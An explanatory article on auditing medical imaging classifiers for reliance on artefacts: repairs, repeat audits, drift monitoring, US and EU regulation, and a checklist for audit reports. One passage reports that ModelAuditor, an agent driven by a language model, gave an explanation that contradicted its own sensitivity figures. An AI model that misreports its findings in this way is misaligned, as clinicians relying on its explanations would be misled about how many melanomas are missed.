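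To measure how well the repairs worked, the team added a black circle to melanoma photographs, a timestamp to images of diseased guts, and extra brightness to X-rays of enlarged hearts. Each cell gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, first on clean images and then on images with the artefact added to every class.

| Repair | Skin | Gut | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 0.28 | 0.97, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.44 |
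| Penalise the direction during further training | 0.86, 0.76 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| Remove the direction from all images | 0.82, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.76 |
| Remove it only where the artefact seems present | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.81, 0.76 |

Penalising the direction, which Fel, Kowal and colleagues also tried in their pneumothorax experiment, worked best in these tests. Removing the direction requires no training but can also remove useful information. In VGG-16, an older network, removing it from all images cut accuracy on clean skin photographs from 0.85 to 0.42, while removing it only where the artefact seemed present kept accuracy at 0.84.

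These figures come from artefacts that the team inserted, so the effect of a repair is easy to measure. They are weaker evidence about real plasters and pacemakers, which vary more and may overlap with signs of disease.

### Why a repaired model needs a new audit

A repair can fail even when measurements of the network's internal activity suggest it worked. When Pahde and colleagues applied the direction penalty to a transformer, the output's measured sensitivity to the artefact's direction fell to 0.00 on all three image collections. Yet the transformer's accuracy with the artefact in every class barely changed, rising from 0.27 to 0.31 on skin images and from 0.25 to 0.31 on X-rays, and staying at 0.42 on gut images. The network was presumably still using the artefact by another route. The new audit therefore has to edit or mask images and record the outputs, whatever the developer reports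 about the network's internal activity.

Repeat testing also has to cover every candidate feature, including those that passed the first time. Müller and Berens point out that a network may have learned several redundant shortcuts and can switch to another when a repair blocks the first. A pneumothorax model that no longer relies on chest drains might rely instead on ECG electrodes, which are also common in very ill patients.

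The auditor also needs images from new patients. If the developer used the first audit set to choose the strength of the penalty, the model may pass the audit on those images but fail on others. The new audit should confirm that the model still responds to real signs of disease. For example, erasing the edge of a collapsed lung should lower the model's score for that condition. If it no longer does, the repair has damaged the model.

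### Simulating likely shifts

Part of the new audit can test the model against changes that have not happened yet. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, a program that simulates such changes under the direction of a language model, by default Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The user supplies a trained model and some images, and describes where the clinic will use it. Two instances of the language model, one proposing and the other criticising, then select performance measures and changes to simulate in a back-and-forth exchange. The catalogue contains 22 changes, including image compression, small rotations and different tissue stains. The program applies the selected changes to a tenth of the images, measures the model's performance, explains the failures in plain language and suggests how to retrain. An audit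 takes 5–10 minutes on a laptop and costs about half a dollar.

The team tried ModelAuditor on a melanoma classifier that had done very well in a 2020 competition, specifying that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness reduced its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. According to ModelAuditor's explanation, the classifier would miss every third melanoma, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing 53% of them, and the classifier missed 41% even before the brightness changes. Users of such a tool should check its explanations against its numbers.

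The classifier's AUROC fell by more than 15% on photographs from other hospitals, and Kuhn and Buettner take this as confirmation of the program's explanations. But those photographs differed in lighting, framing and background, so the drop does not show which difference caused it.

The team then retrained networks for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images, using the variations ModelAuditor had suggested. They report that this recovered 15–25% of the performance lost on data from elsewhere, although in another passage of the paper they write that it recovered most of the loss. A standard set of random variations helped less, and on skin images from Australia the models did worse with it than with no variations.

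The changes the paper describes affect the whole image, so a program that varies brightness, blur and zoom would probably not reveal that a model relies on a chest drain. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete and recommend continuous monitoring once a model is in use.

### Monitoring without labels

Confirmed diagnoses often arrive weeks after the scan, if at all. A hospital can watch several other signals in the meantime.

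| Signal | What it requires | Example of a change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics, such as brightness, noise and the scanner's software version | The images and their file headers | A new scanner |
| Internal activity, compared with that on the audit set | The model's weights | An unfamiliar kind of image that nobody had listed |
| Rates of candidate features, such as drains per 100 X-rays | A detector for each feature | A new treatment routine |
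| Output rates, such as the share of patients flagged | A log of scores | A new version of the model |

Each signal needs an alarm threshold. Suppose a model scores 200 X-rays a week and normally flags 10% of them, or 20. Random variation has a standard deviation of about 4, so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 33 flagged X-rays. If the true rate rises to 12%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only about 3%. Over half a year, however, the model would flag about 624 X-rays instead of 520, a difference of almost five standard deviations. The hospital should track running totals as well as weekly counts.

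Watching more signals produces more false alarms. A hospital that checks 50 independent signals weekly, with alarms set at three standard deviations, can expect about seven false alarms a year. Many real alarms will also be harmless, because a new scanner can change the image statistics without affecting any decisions.

The opposite error, missing a real decline, is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a month, of which 20 show pneumothorax, and its doctors begin to treat small collapses without a drain. The share of pneumothorax patients with a drain falls from 80% to 50%, a difference of only six patients a month. The invented model's sensitivity then drops from 84% to 67.5%, so it misses about twice as many cases but flags only about three fewer patients a month. If it also flags 50 healthy patients a month, the total falls from about 67 to 64, well within random variation.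 No alarm would go off for a long time.

Drift alarms also cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start, because they compare new data with a baseline that already contains it.

The hospital can also monitor reliance directly, without waiting for diagnoses. Each month, it can erase the drain from the X-rays of 25 randomly chosen new patients and count how often the model's decision reverses. After a year it will have tested 300 patients, enough to renew an upper bound of 1% on the reversal rate if no decision reversed and conditions stayed stable. When diagnoses arrive, the hospital should calculate sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain to see whether the reliance is harming anyone.

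### Changes that call for a new audit

Because alarms can be slow or silent, certain events should trigger a new audit by themselves.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or scanner software | The images may contain features that the audit set lacked | The editing tool and the reversal rate on the new images |
| New version of the model | The weights are different | Every feature again |
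| New patient group, such as children | The audit set did not represent these patients | A random sample from the new group |
| Changed treatment practice | The feature accompanies the disease more or less often | Sensitivity with and without the feature, then the reversal rate |

Doctors can usually tell the auditor about a change in treatment before it shows in the data, so the hospital should name someone to report such changes. The hospital can also check for unannounced software updates by running a fixed set of X-ray files through the system after every maintenance visit. If the score for any file changes, someone has altered the model or the processing around it.

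### What the rules require

In the United States, makers can get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is FDA's final guidance on these plans. As the law firm Knobbe Martens explains, a plan describes which modifications the maker will make and how it will assess them. The maker can then carry out the approved changes without a new application, so a hospital should ask for notice of each change and run a new audit each time.

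FDA's broader document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers a product's whole life and includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. It is a draft marked as not for implementation, and the FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, reads the guidance as expecting makers to describe the model's architecture, validate it across representative populations, address bias and monitor it for drift. A maker could do all of this without testing which features the model relies on. FDA guidance is also not legally enforceable, so makers would not have to run such tests even if it recommended them.

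The European Union regulates medical AI through its medical device rules and, increasingly, its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the obligations for high-risk AI and, according to the National Law Review, took effect on 27 July 2026. A European Parliament summary gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, which include medical devices according to the law firm Cobalt. Until then, the main requirements for AI in medical devices come from the 2017 medical device regulations.

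Those regulations may change too. The Commission proposed simplifying them in December 2025, which the European Parliament (2025) describes as a way to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026). If lawmakers adopt it, the AI Act's requirements for these products could change before they apply.

Under the amended AI Act, the AI requirements become part of the ordinary device assessment instead of a separate procedure. They cover risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, but the Act does not specifically require evidence of which image features a model relies on. A manufacturer could use an audit of those features to help show that a model meets these requirements, and a regulator could ask for one, but neither has to.

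Access is limited as well. The maker writes its technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies, which assess products before sale. The Act allows a notified body to examine the training data and, if other means are not enough, the trained model. It does not give this right to a university team or a hospital's own auditor, who must negotiate access in a contract or work with the model's outputs.

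Two provisions may help a hospital. Under the amended Act, organisations that use AI may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. If a hospital modifies a high-risk system so substantially that it legally becomes the provider, the original maker generally has to tell it about known failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The hospital would also take on the provider's legal duties, so few are likely to choose this route just to get access.

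### A checklist for judging an audit report

Since no regulator prescribes the format of such an audit, whoever receives the report has to judge its quality. A sound report should allow the reader to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the report name the exact version of the model, and is that the version in use?
2. Did the auditor fix the feature, the patient population, the size of effect and the tolerance before seeing the results?
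3. Does the report list every feature tested, including those that passed, and explain how the auditor chose them?
4. Did the auditor change the feature and record the model's output, instead of relying on a heat map, a probe or the name of a neuron?
5. Did the auditor run controls, such as masking an equal area elsewhere or redrawing a region that should not matter?
6. Did someone check the edited images for unintended changes, and does the report say how many edits failed?
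7. Did the readers who judged the edits see real images mixed in, and does the report give each reader's results?
8. Does the sample consist of randomly chosen patients who have the feature, with each patient counted once?
9. Does the report give an upper bound as well as an estimate, adjusted for the number of features tested?
10. Does it give separate results for patients with and without the feature, and are there enough patients in the smaller group?
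11. If the developer repaired the model, did the auditor test all the features again on new patients?
12. Does the report state what access the auditor had, who paid for the audit and who selected the images?
13. Does it say which scanners, patients and treatments the result covers, which changes would void it, and who will watch for them?
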